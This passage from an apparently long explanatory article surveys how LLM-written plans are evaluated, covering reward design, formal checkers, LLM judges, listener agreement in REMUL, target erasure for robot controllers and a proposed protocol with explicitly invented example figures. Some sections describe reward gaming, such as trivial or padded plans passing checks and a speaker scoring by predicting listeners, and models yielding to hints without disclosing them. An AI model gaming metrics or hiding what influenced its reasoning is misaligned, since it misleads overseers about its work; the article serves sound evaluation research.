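Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on the new kinds of problems. Only 23.0% of the plans were executable, but more than half of those were valid. Ranking the models by executability alone would put the one that solved the most problems near the bottom.

Rewarding only valid plans would have given this model little to learn from, because most of its attempts at hard problems failed. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for resembling a correct reference plan:

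reward = 1 if the plan is valid; otherwise, length of the longest unbroken run of actions shared with the reference / length of the reference

The correct refund plan has seven steps, including the approval. The six-step plan omits the approval but matches the three steps before it and the three after it. The longest matching run is three steps, so the plan's reward is 3/7, or 0.43.

This reward measures how closely a plan resembles a reference plan, which can differ sharply from whether it is executable. A refund plan that omits only "Open the order" matches the other six steps and earns 0.86, although none of its steps can run. An invalid plan that is close to a correct solution other than the reference may earn almost nothing. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn acknowledge this bias and suggest comparing plans with several references. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues faced a similar problem because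 they used overlap with human-written household plans as a cheap substitute for human ratings, and most tasks had only one human-written plan.

The reward still seems to have helped. When the researchers trained on a tenth of the longer problems and tested on the rest, training with the reward improved validity more than ordinary training on the same tenth.

### Testing agents against formal semantics

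A test from October 2026 found that executability and success were usually close. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of which had no solution. Each task had a hidden PDDL model that determined which actions were possible. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and moving hospital patients between beds.

They tested four older models that don't reason at length before answering, because most of the prompting methods under test were proposed for such models. The results are therefore better evidence about those methods than about what current models can do.

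In the offline condition, a model wrote a complete plan or declared the task impossible, and a standard validator checked the answer. In the online condition, the model acted one step at a time and could inspect the situation whenever it wanted. An action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. The table shows the share of attempts that were executable, followed by the share that succeeded, on the 40 solvable tasks:

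| Model | Offline, direct request | Offline, chain of thought | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% / 57.5% | 80.0% / 77.5% | 52.5% / 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% / 12.5% | 32.5% / 27.5% | 20.0% / 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.5% / 45.0% | 65.0% / 62.5% | 42.5% / 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 45.0% / 25.0% | 27.5% / 22.5% | 17.5% / 12.5% |

Most offline failures came from actions whose preconditions were not met. Depending on the prompting method, 46–64% of plans contained such an action, while 2.5–9% were executable but missed the goal. Since 1.3% were malformed, checking only whether plans parse would have missed nearly all the failures.

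Flash-Lite is the exception. Chain of thought lowered its executability by 17.5 points but its success by only 2.5 points, or one task. Many of the plans that were executable only without chain of thought didn't reach the goal.

Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success by 20 points, but neither this gain nor any other from a prompting method remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 40 tasks, an offline difference had to be at least 25 points to be significant, so some of the gains may still be real. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered success for three of the four models.

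The online results bear more directly on whether to plan before acting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, in their setup, acting online can't be harder than planning offline if the agent is allowed enough calls, because it could read the whole task in four calls, write the plan it would have written offline, and carry it out. Every successful offline plan was short enough to do this within the call limit. Yet every model did worse online, and GPT-4o's best score fell from 77.5% to 40.0%.

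The agents inspected the situation before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the attempts in which they acted, they never inspected it. Adding a second model call to criticize each proposed action didn't help, perhaps because the critic was given the same history and couldn't inspect anything. Missing inspections can't fully explain the drop, since offline planners don't inspect anything. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. This supports planning first, but the study didn't include an agent that wrote a full plan and then acted on it.

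The models also rarely identified impossible tasks as impossible. They did so in 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those were on a single task. This weakness would not show up in a benchmark that had only solvable tasks. The models wrongly called a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts.

### Repairing part of a plan

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a validator block impossible actions before they take effect. The planner could then correct the faulty part of the plan and keep the rest. In the refund plan, the planner would add the approval before step 4.

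Kumar and colleagues built a system for partial repairs, Plan-and-Patch, but it begins a repair after a failed run, not after a checker rejects the plan. All their planners' test plans had passed the format checks, so a parser would have found nothing to fix. A repair has four stages:

1. The executor carries out the plan and fails.
2. It reviews the plan, its actions and the error messages, then selects the steps to revise and explains why.
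3. The planner rewrites those steps and leaves the text before and after them unchanged.
4. The executor runs the repaired plan from the beginning.

One of the two planners was a diffusion language model, like LLaDA, which can fill a gap using the text on both sides. The other was an ordinary language model trained to do the same. When the executor selected the steps, the diffusion planner's repairs fixed 14.3% of failed household plans and 24.5% of failed crafting plans. The ordinary planner's repairs fixed 17.5% and 30.6%.

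Repairs were difficult partly because the faults were hard to find. Kumar and colleagues also had a judge model select the steps to repair, using a correct reference plan. This raised the repair success rate on the same failures by 12 points for the diffusion planner and 8.6 points for the ordinary one.

The paper reports that repairs raised the diffusion planner's total success on household tasks from 44.0% to 59.9%, and attributes this to steps the executor selected. But the judge's repair rate of 28.4% would produce the 59.9% total. At the executor's rate of 14.3%, the total would be about 52%.

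Many of the plans may not have needed repair. The executor was Qwen3-8B, a small model. When Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the diffusion planner's household plans, it succeeded with 96.3% of them, so at least 70 of the 75 plans that failed with Qwen worked with Sonnet. Sonnet may have corrected some mistakes as it went, but the steps where Qwen failed also looked sound. Of the 106 household failures traceable to a step, 103 occurred at a step identical to one in the reference plan. A failed run by a weak executor is therefore poor evidence of a bad plan, and checking preconditions first could prevent needless repairs.

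### Training against a checker

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, used a checker to train a planner based on Qwen3-8B. The tasks came from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of household activities, and each listed the objects, the starting facts and the goal conditions. The checker skips failed steps and continues, so it can report both how much of the goal a plan reaches and whether any step failed. The main part of the reward is:

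reward = −0.5 + 2.5 × (share of goal conditions met) − 1 if any step failed + 0.5 if all goal conditions are met

Four versions of the refund plan show how this works:

| Plan | Goal conditions met | Any failed step? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets approval, then pays | 2 of 2 | No | 2.5 |
| Tries to pay, gets approval, pays again | 2 of 2 | Yes | 1.5 |
| Leaves out the payment | 1 of 2 | No | 0.75 |
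| Tries to pay without approval | 1 of 2 | Yes | −0.25 |

The planner gets credit for partial progress but scores highest for a valid plan. The penalty for failed steps is the same whether one step fails or ten.

A separate reward gave valid plans up to half a point extra for short responses, but only while the planner's recent success rate stayed near its best. To qualify, a response had to be within 200 tokens of the shortest valid response so far for that task, or within 400 tokens if fewer than half of the planner's attempts at the task were valid. Shi and colleagues waited for correct plans before rewarding brevity because early pressure to be brief can remove steps the plan needs.

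The results on the held-out tasks were:

| Planner | Reached the goal | Reached it with no failed step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 83.0% | 77.3% |
| After imitating valid plans | 95.9% | 92.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| After reinforcement learning with the length reward | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 90.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 93.8% | 92.8% |

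The gap between the columns comes from plans that reached the goal but included an impossible step, which a check of the final state would miss. Qwen3.5-35B reached the goal in 90.7% of cases, but about one in six of those plans included such a step.

The length reward cut the average response from 999 tokens to 207 without making the plans less reliable. The 1.1-point gain in validity amounts to only about two of the 194 test cases. The shorter responses don't necessarily contain fewer actions, because the token count includes the planner's reasoning. Outside household tasks, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was lower with the length reward (30.0%) than without it (37.8%).

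The comparison with GPT-5.4 favors the trained planner, which learned from the same checker that graded it. The result shows that a small model can learn one checker's rules very well, but not that a robot could carry out the plans in a real home.

### Plans that pass without being useful

A plan can avoid failed steps by attempting very little. A refund plan that consists only of "Open the order" gets a perfect score for parsing, permitted actions, execution fidelity and formal executability. Even an empty plan is formally executable, since it has no preconditions to violate. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn therefore counted a plan as executable only if it had more than three actions. This rule excludes the shortest plans but not long ones full of harmless steps. Adding six such steps to the start of the failed refund plan would raise its execution fidelity from 50% to 75%.

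Checking validity excludes trivial plans, but it requires a formal goal, and many household tasks don't have one. Researchers have used human ratings instead. In *PlaSma* (2023), which trained small models to plan, raters judged only 66.66% of the human-written VirtualHome plans to be correct, although all were executable.

*Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found an automatic executability check less informative than human ratings. The system breaks a task into small functions described in words, writes several versions of each, and searches for a combination that passes given tests. In VirtualHome, the test was whether the resulting plan would run. Because the system had searched for plans that would run, passing this test was only weak evidence of their quality.

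When people ranked Parsel's plans against executable plans from an earlier method, they judged Parsel's more accurate in 69% of comparisons. Measuring executability couldn't have shown this difference, because all the plans were executable. But people also miss problems that a checker catches, as the high ratings for GPT-3's household plans showed.

A checker is also limited to the rules someone has given it. The refund software lets the planner email a customer about a payment that never happened, because its only precondition for an email is an open order. Shi and colleagues' checker treats "clean" and "repair" as single actions, so it can't check whether a robot could physically do them.

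The goal can be wrong too. One BEHAVIOR-1K task asks for three Easter eggs beside a single tree, but the official formal goal puts one of them beside a shrub, so a plan that followed the instruction would fail the check.

### Multiplying executability by quality

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Open Grounded Planning*, proposed a measure that gives little credit to executable but useless plans. Their tasks came mainly from wikiHow, a collection of how-to guides, and planners had to choose steps from libraries that averaged more than 20,000 actions. The measure has three parts:

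- **Executability:** plans that use only actions from the library / all plans
- **Quality:** executable plans that ChatGPT prefers to a reference plan / executable plans
- **Pass rate:** executability × quality

The number of executable plans cancels out, so the pass rate is simply the share of all plans that are both executable and preferred. Some results on the wikiHow tasks were:

| Model and method | Executability | Quality | Pass rate |
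|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, choosing steps one at a time with backtracking | 97.9% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, drafting a plan and then finding matching actions | 67.8% | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, drafting a plan and then finding matching actions | 69.5% | 60.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, repeatedly rewriting a draft with library actions | 93.0% | 58.7% | 54.6% |

Vicuna's most executable plans were nearly useless. The same backtracking method worked better with GPT-3.5, but its plans often repeated steps. One plan for building a chick brooder included "Move the chicks to a brooder" three times.

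The pass rate corrects the ranking, but it combines imprecise measures of executability and quality. Executability here requires only that the actions exist in the library, so the failed refund plan would count as executable. Quality is measured against a reference plan, so a plan can do the task and still lose to the reference. A planner exactly as good as the reference would score about 50%.

ChatGPT also tends to favor longer answers and answers in certain positions. Guo and colleagues had it judge each pair in both orders, instructed it to penalize redundant steps, and compared a sample of its judgments with human ones, but they acknowledge that some bias remains. The measure therefore lacks the main advantage of a rule-based check, which is that the score doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

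## Scoring a plan by what its readers do with it

A rule-based checker needs a list of permitted actions, and most plans in ordinary language don't come with one. A step such as "Find out which orders qualify" has no formal precondition, and no simulator can run it. But researchers can give the plan to other models and measure what they do with it. One such measure is uplift, which requires knowing the correct answers. Another, which doesn't, is whether several models reading the same plan reach the same conclusion.

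### REMUL: can another model finish the reasoning?

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, call reasoning executable if a similarly capable model can continue it to the same answer. They call this "soft execution", in contrast to running a program. Their training method, REMUL, uses a speaker, which is the model in training, and three listeners:

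1. The speaker reasons through a question and gives an answer.
2. A program cuts the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Each listener continues from each cut and gives its own answer, without seeing the speaker's answer.
4. The speaker earns one point for every listener's answer that matches its own.

With three listeners and three cuts, the score runs from 0 to 9. It doesn't depend on whether the speaker's answer is right. Suppose the speaker wrongly takes 10% of all three orders in the refund question and answers $18. If the listeners also reach $18 in seven of their nine attempts, the speaker scores 7. A speaker that correctly answers $14 scores only 5 if the listeners reach $14 in five attempts.

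The text the listeners receive isn't strictly a plan, because the speaker has already begun the calculation. But since the text is cut short, another model has to finish the work from what is written.

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained two speakers, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 reasoning questions. The listeners were those two models and Ministral-3-14B. After training, each speaker works alone, so the main results describe its own answers and reasoning rather than the listeners' performance.

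One test measured whether the speaker disclosed what had influenced it. The researchers asked each question twice, the second time with a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A". When the answer changed, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. These are the changes for Qwen3-14B, in percentage points, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Hints disclosed |
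|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | −3.2 | +4.1 |
| Correct answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 |
| Agreement and correct answers in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Agreement first, then answers separately (REMUL) | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Disclosure of hints only | −4.9 | +12.6 |

Rewarding agreement alone made the model more open about hints but less accurate. Combining agreement and correctness in one reward made it worse on both measures. During that training, the agreement part rose slowly and the correctness part hardly rose.

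REMUL recovers the accuracy by separating the two goals. It first trains the speaker for agreement, then adds a small set of weights and trains only those to produce correct answers. In the second stage, only errors in the final answer's tokens count, so training doesn't directly push the model to change its reasoning. REMUL then merges the added weights into the model. The separation is imperfect because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. The gain in disclosure fell from 4.1 to 2.5 points.

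Other tests suggest that the reasoning itself improved. REMUL's answers depended more on the reasoning before them, as measured by cutting that reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The speaker also changed direction less, which leaves an executor fewer abandoned ideas to sort through. On the hardest test set, phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" fell from 4.37 to 3.70 per response.

The gains in disclosure are less secure. On the same test set, the percentages and counts in the paper imply that the original model changed its answer 60 times and mentioned the hint in 34 of those cases. After training on agreement alone, it changed its answer 55 times and still mentioned the hint in 34. The disclosure rate therefore rose five points because the model made five fewer changes without mentioning the hint. The researchers also detected disclosure by searching for phrases such as "You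 said" and "I agree", which can appear for other reasons. The model trained with REMUL gave in to hints slightly more often, in 41.8% of cases instead of 38.6%.

The choice of listeners also mattered. On two test sets, three different listeners raised disclosure by an average of 2.7 points, while three copies of the speaker raised it by less than one point, perhaps because a copy fills gaps in the reasoning the same way the speaker would. One listener chosen at random did no better than the copies on disclosure, and accuracy fell below the original model's.

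### Agreement needs a baseline

Readers may agree because the question is easy. If all three listeners answer $14 after reading a quarter of the reasoning, they might have given the same answer without reading any of it. REMUL's score doesn't subtract the agreement that would have occurred without the reasoning.

This matters less in training than in evaluation, because training compares attempts at the same question. It still matters in training, though, because two attempts can end in different answers. Suppose the listeners, working without any reasoning, would answer $14 six times out of nine and $18 once. An attempt that ends in $14 then starts five points ahead of one that ends in $18, so the speaker can earn points by predicting what the listeners would say anyway. Researchers need the baseline when they compare planners on different problems.

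Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, included such a baseline. They gave five models either the same reasoning or an empty space in its place, and measured how often pairs of models agreed. A separate model first removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning. On medical calculations, agreement rose from 25% with no reasoning to as much as 66% with shared reasoning. On a task where models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement, measured by similarity of meaning, rose from 54% to 62%. The final figures are close, but the reasoning added up to 41 points on the first task and only 8 on the second.

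The readers also agreed on wrong answers, so agreement can show that a text leads its readers to the same answer, but not that the answer is right. On the medical calculations, GPT-OSS-20B was right 45% of the time with no reasoning and 24% of the time with reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 18% to 44%. Further training of one small model raised agreement among its readers from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

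A related experiment suggests that most of what readers learn from a model's reasoning isn't specific to that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge tried to predict models' answers. Reasoning from a Llama model improved the judge's predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. But some of this improvement may come from answers leaked in the reasoning, which would help the judge predict the answers of any model that tends to be right.

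### Judges that ignore the execution

A cheaper method is to have a language model grade the plan without running it. Agent GPA, the framework from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, has separate judges for different parts of an agent's work, including one for the quality of its plan. That judge gives a score from 0 to 3:

- **3:** the plan addresses the request, every step is necessary and possible with the available tools, and there is enough detail to carry it out.
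- **1 or 2:** the plan is generally workable, but some steps are unclear, unnecessary or missing.
- **0:** the plan doesn't address the request or can't achieve it, because critical steps are missing or rest on invented facts.

The judge receives the full record of the run, with strict instructions to ignore what the agent did after writing the plan, but it may still find more fault with the plan after reading about a failure. If the agent replanned, the judge has to read the errors that led to the new plan. Oota and colleagues gave a judge of this kind only the goal, the tools and the plan, and its scores were only weakly related to success.

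Agent GPA's plan judge matched human graders moderately well. With the two middle scores merged, it gave the same grade as the human in 69.5% of 59 test runs, compared with 86.4% for the judge of plan adherence. On the original scale, the plan judge was within one point of the human in 96.6% of runs, but this is an easy standard when there are only four possible scores.

The judge was worse at finding specific faults. Human annotators had marked 281 errors in the test runs, 14 of which concerned the quality of a plan, and the judge found 10 of those 14. Only 37% of the errors it flagged were among the 14, which implies about 17 false alarms, though some of these may have been real faults that the annotators missed. The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.5%, but a judge that never reported a plan error would have scored 95%, because such errors were rare.

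The plan judge was also the least consistent of the six over five runs each on the same material. Its agreement with itself was 0.628, where 1 is perfect. Automatically rewriting its instructions raised this to 0.814, which makes the score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate.

Giving the judge a reference answer can help. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human annotators in 92.22% of cases with a reference answer and 80.83% without one. When no reference exists, a judge can prepare one. The judge in *Harness Handbook* (2026), which grades plans for changing software, reads the request and the original code and lists the places a correct plan must find. It sees the plans only after making this list, so a persuasive plan can't influence the list, though the list may still be wrong.

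Judges may be weakest on the qualities closest to executability. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) compared the average scores of three judges with human ratings on eight criteria. On six criteria, the scores matched the human ratings exactly in at least 60% of cases. The two exceptions were physical plausibility and effectiveness, which concern whether a plan could be carried out and whether it would work.

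### Can the executor do each step by itself?

An executor may fail with a plan because it can't do one of the steps. Testing the steps separately can show this. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed such a test for university problems in science, mathematics and engineering. They split each instructor's solution into a series of small questions with answers, which human experts checked.

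The unit execution test then gives the executor the original problem, all the earlier questions with their correct answers, and the next question. For the refund problem, the executor might be given that the qualifying orders are $60 and $80, and have to calculate 10% of each. An earlier mistake can't affect the result, because the executor always starts from correct information.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to solve as a whole. At most positions, the model answered about 80 to 90% of the individual questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the ability to do single steps is not the main bottleneck.

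The numbers alone don't support that conclusion, because errors in single steps could explain most of the failures. The failed text problems averaged about 11 steps. If a model does each step correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes all 11 correctly only 17% of the time.

The researchers also gave the model parts of the solution and asked for the final answer. Questions with their answers helped much more than the questions alone. One question with its answer sometimes helped nearly as much as a long list of questions without answers. Like a plan, a list of questions specifies what to work out and in what order. This suggests that when a plan contains intermediate answers, much of its benefit may come from them, so removing only the final answer isn't enough to test the plan's steps.

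A step that an executor can't do may be worse than no step. *From Plan to Action* found that agents fixed some bugs only after the researchers removed the instruction to reproduce the bug first, mainly because the agents couldn't write a good test to reproduce it. The shorter plan suited those agents better, though a judge might reasonably rate it lower for leaving out a standard step.

### Erasing a robot's targets

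An executor may be able to do every step and still ignore the plan. Researchers can test for this by changing the plan and checking whether the executor's behavior changes. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a robot controller in which one model plans a series of waypoints and another produces the movements. Each waypoint contains a target position, a gripper setting and a duration. The second model also sees the camera images and the instruction, so it can do the task without the waypoints.

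They used two measures:

sensitivity = (typical change in movement when the waypoint changes) / (typical change in movement when only the random noise changes)

utility = (success rate with the plan) − (success rate with the targets erased)

The denominator of sensitivity matters because the executor's movements vary between runs even with the same plan. A sensitivity of 100% means that changing the waypoint alters the movements as much as running the model again with different noise.

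To erase a target, Xie and colleagues replaced it with the robot's current position. They ran 500 simulated attempts at long tasks with each version of the executor:

| Executor | Sensitivity to the target | Success with the plan | Success with targets erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| With the target fed directly into every layer | 348% | 15% | About 1% |
| Final version | 42.6% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

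The original executor succeeded 91% of the time without using the target locations in the plan. It did respond to the camera image, since swapping the image changed its movements by 281% of the noise level. The success rate alone gave no reason to suspect that the targets were useless.

The second version failed for the opposite reason. In training, the distance to the target almost exactly equaled the sum of the movements the executor had to produce, so the executor could do well by following the target without using the images. Its response to the images fell to 27% of the original level, and it could no longer correct its course. High sensitivity to a plan is therefore not necessarily good.

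For the final version, the researchers made the targets less reliable during training by adding noise and sometimes leaving them out. They also used the targets only in the early part of generating each movement and left the fine adjustments to vision. This version followed the plan and succeeded more often.

However, the 7.4-point utility overstates what the plan adds. Replacing a target with the current position removes information, but it also in effect tells the robot to stay where it is. Training had also made the executor more dependent on targets. With the targets erased, it did worse than the original executor, which had never used them. With the targets intact, it beat the original by 5.2 points. The researchers trained each version only once, so part of that gain could be chance.

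Changing a step in a plan written in words is equivalent to erasing a target, but the change has to look natural. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten edits to a model's reasoning had little effect on its decisions, while replacement sentences the model generated itself had much larger effects. The model may correct edits that look unnatural. An executor reading another model's plan may react differently, but it is safer to have the planner write the altered step.

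### A protocol for plans in ordinary language

These measures have different blind spots, and together they cover most of them. A test could use several executors from different developers and give each one the same problems under five conditions:

| Condition | What the executor receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | The problem | What the executor can do alone |
| Unrelated plan | The problem and a plan of equal length for another problem | The effect of extra text |
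| Intact plan | The problem and the plan as written | The plan's total effect |
| Cleaned plan | The plan without any calculated results | The effect without leaked answers |
| Altered plan | The cleaned plan with one step changed | Whether the executor carries out the steps |

Cleaning should remove what the planner has calculated and keep what the executor needs to be told. In the refund plan, this means deleting $6, $8 and $14 but keeping the 10% rate and the $50 threshold. Removing the threshold would make the plan underspecified, and the plan's benefit would be wrongly attributed to leaks.

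The altered step should lead to a different answer that the researcher knows in advance. It should also change the procedure rather than a fact, because a false fact can mislead even an executor that ignores the steps. If "Add the amounts" becomes "Subtract the smaller amount from the larger", an executor that follows the plan answers $2, which it is unlikely to reach any other way.

An executor that still answers $14 may have ignored the plan, or it may have detected that the altered step makes no sense. A second, visible but harmless alteration, such as changing which order to calculate first, can help distinguish these cases. An executor that follows the harmless change but not the harmful one is reading the plan and correcting the faulty step.

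The unrelated plan can mislead an executor, as the substitution experiments with language models showed, so the real plan has to outperform both the unrelated plan and no plan. Running every condition several times shows how much the answers vary by chance. *Plans Fade Fast* also recommends testing paraphrased plans, which would show how much results depend on wording when the steps stay the same.

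### One hundred invented problems

Suppose two planners, A and B, each write five-step plans for 100 problems. Executor 1 is strong and executor 2 is weak. All the numbers below are invented. They give the number of problems, out of 100, with each result:

| Condition and result | A's plans, executor 1 | A's plans, executor 2 | B's plans, executor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan: correct | 60 | 30 | 60 |
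| Unrelated plan: correct | 59 | 28 | 61 |
| Intact plan: correct | 85 | 66 | 63 |
| Cleaned plan: correct | 78 | 52 | 61 |
| Altered plan: correct | 75 | 17 | 12 |
| Altered plan: gave the altered step's answer | 4 | 46 | 80 |

In the first column, A's plans raise accuracy without executor 1 following them. With the calculated results removed, executor 1 still solves 18 more problems than it does alone. When one step is wrong, it solves nearly as many, and it gives the answer that step leads to only four times. It probably takes the method or a missing fact from the plan and then solves the problem its own way, or else it corrects the wrong step. The harmless alteration would help to decide between these explanations. If executor 1 ignores that alteration too, a sentence naming the method might help as much as the whole plan.

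With the same plans, Executor 2 gives the altered step's answer for 46 problems, so it often carries out the steps. It also benefits more from leaked results, which account for 14 of its 36 extra correct answers with the intact plan. The unit execution test could help explain why it solves only 52 problems with the cleaned plan. If it does 88% of single steps correctly and its errors are independent, it would complete a five-step plan about 53% of the time. In that case, the plans may be fine and the executor may need simpler steps or a calculator.

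In the third column, executor 1 follows B's plans without becoming more accurate. It gives the altered step's answer for 80 problems, but the cleaned plans raise its score by only one. The totals don't show why, so the next step is to compare the results problem by problem:

| | Correct with B's cleaned plan | Wrong with B's cleaned plan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a plan | 42 | 18 |
| Wrong without a plan | 19 | 21 |

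With B's plans, executor 1 solves 19 problems it fails without a plan, and fails 18 it otherwise solves. Some of these changes would happen by chance, so the researcher should also compare two runs without a plan. If those differ on only 10 problems, most of the 37 changes probably come from the plans. B's plans then need fewer mistakes, and making them easier to follow could even do harm. If the plans had changed almost no results, they would more likely be describing what executor 1 already does.

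Which planner looks better for executor 1 would depend on the measure. Planner A has the higher uplift, 18 points to 1, but planner B would probably score higher on whether the executor reaches the answer the plan leads to.

Even 100 problems leave considerable uncertainty. If the results in different conditions were independent, the 18-point gain from A's cleaned plans would have a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 7 points that executor 1 seems to gain from leaked results could easily be due to chance.
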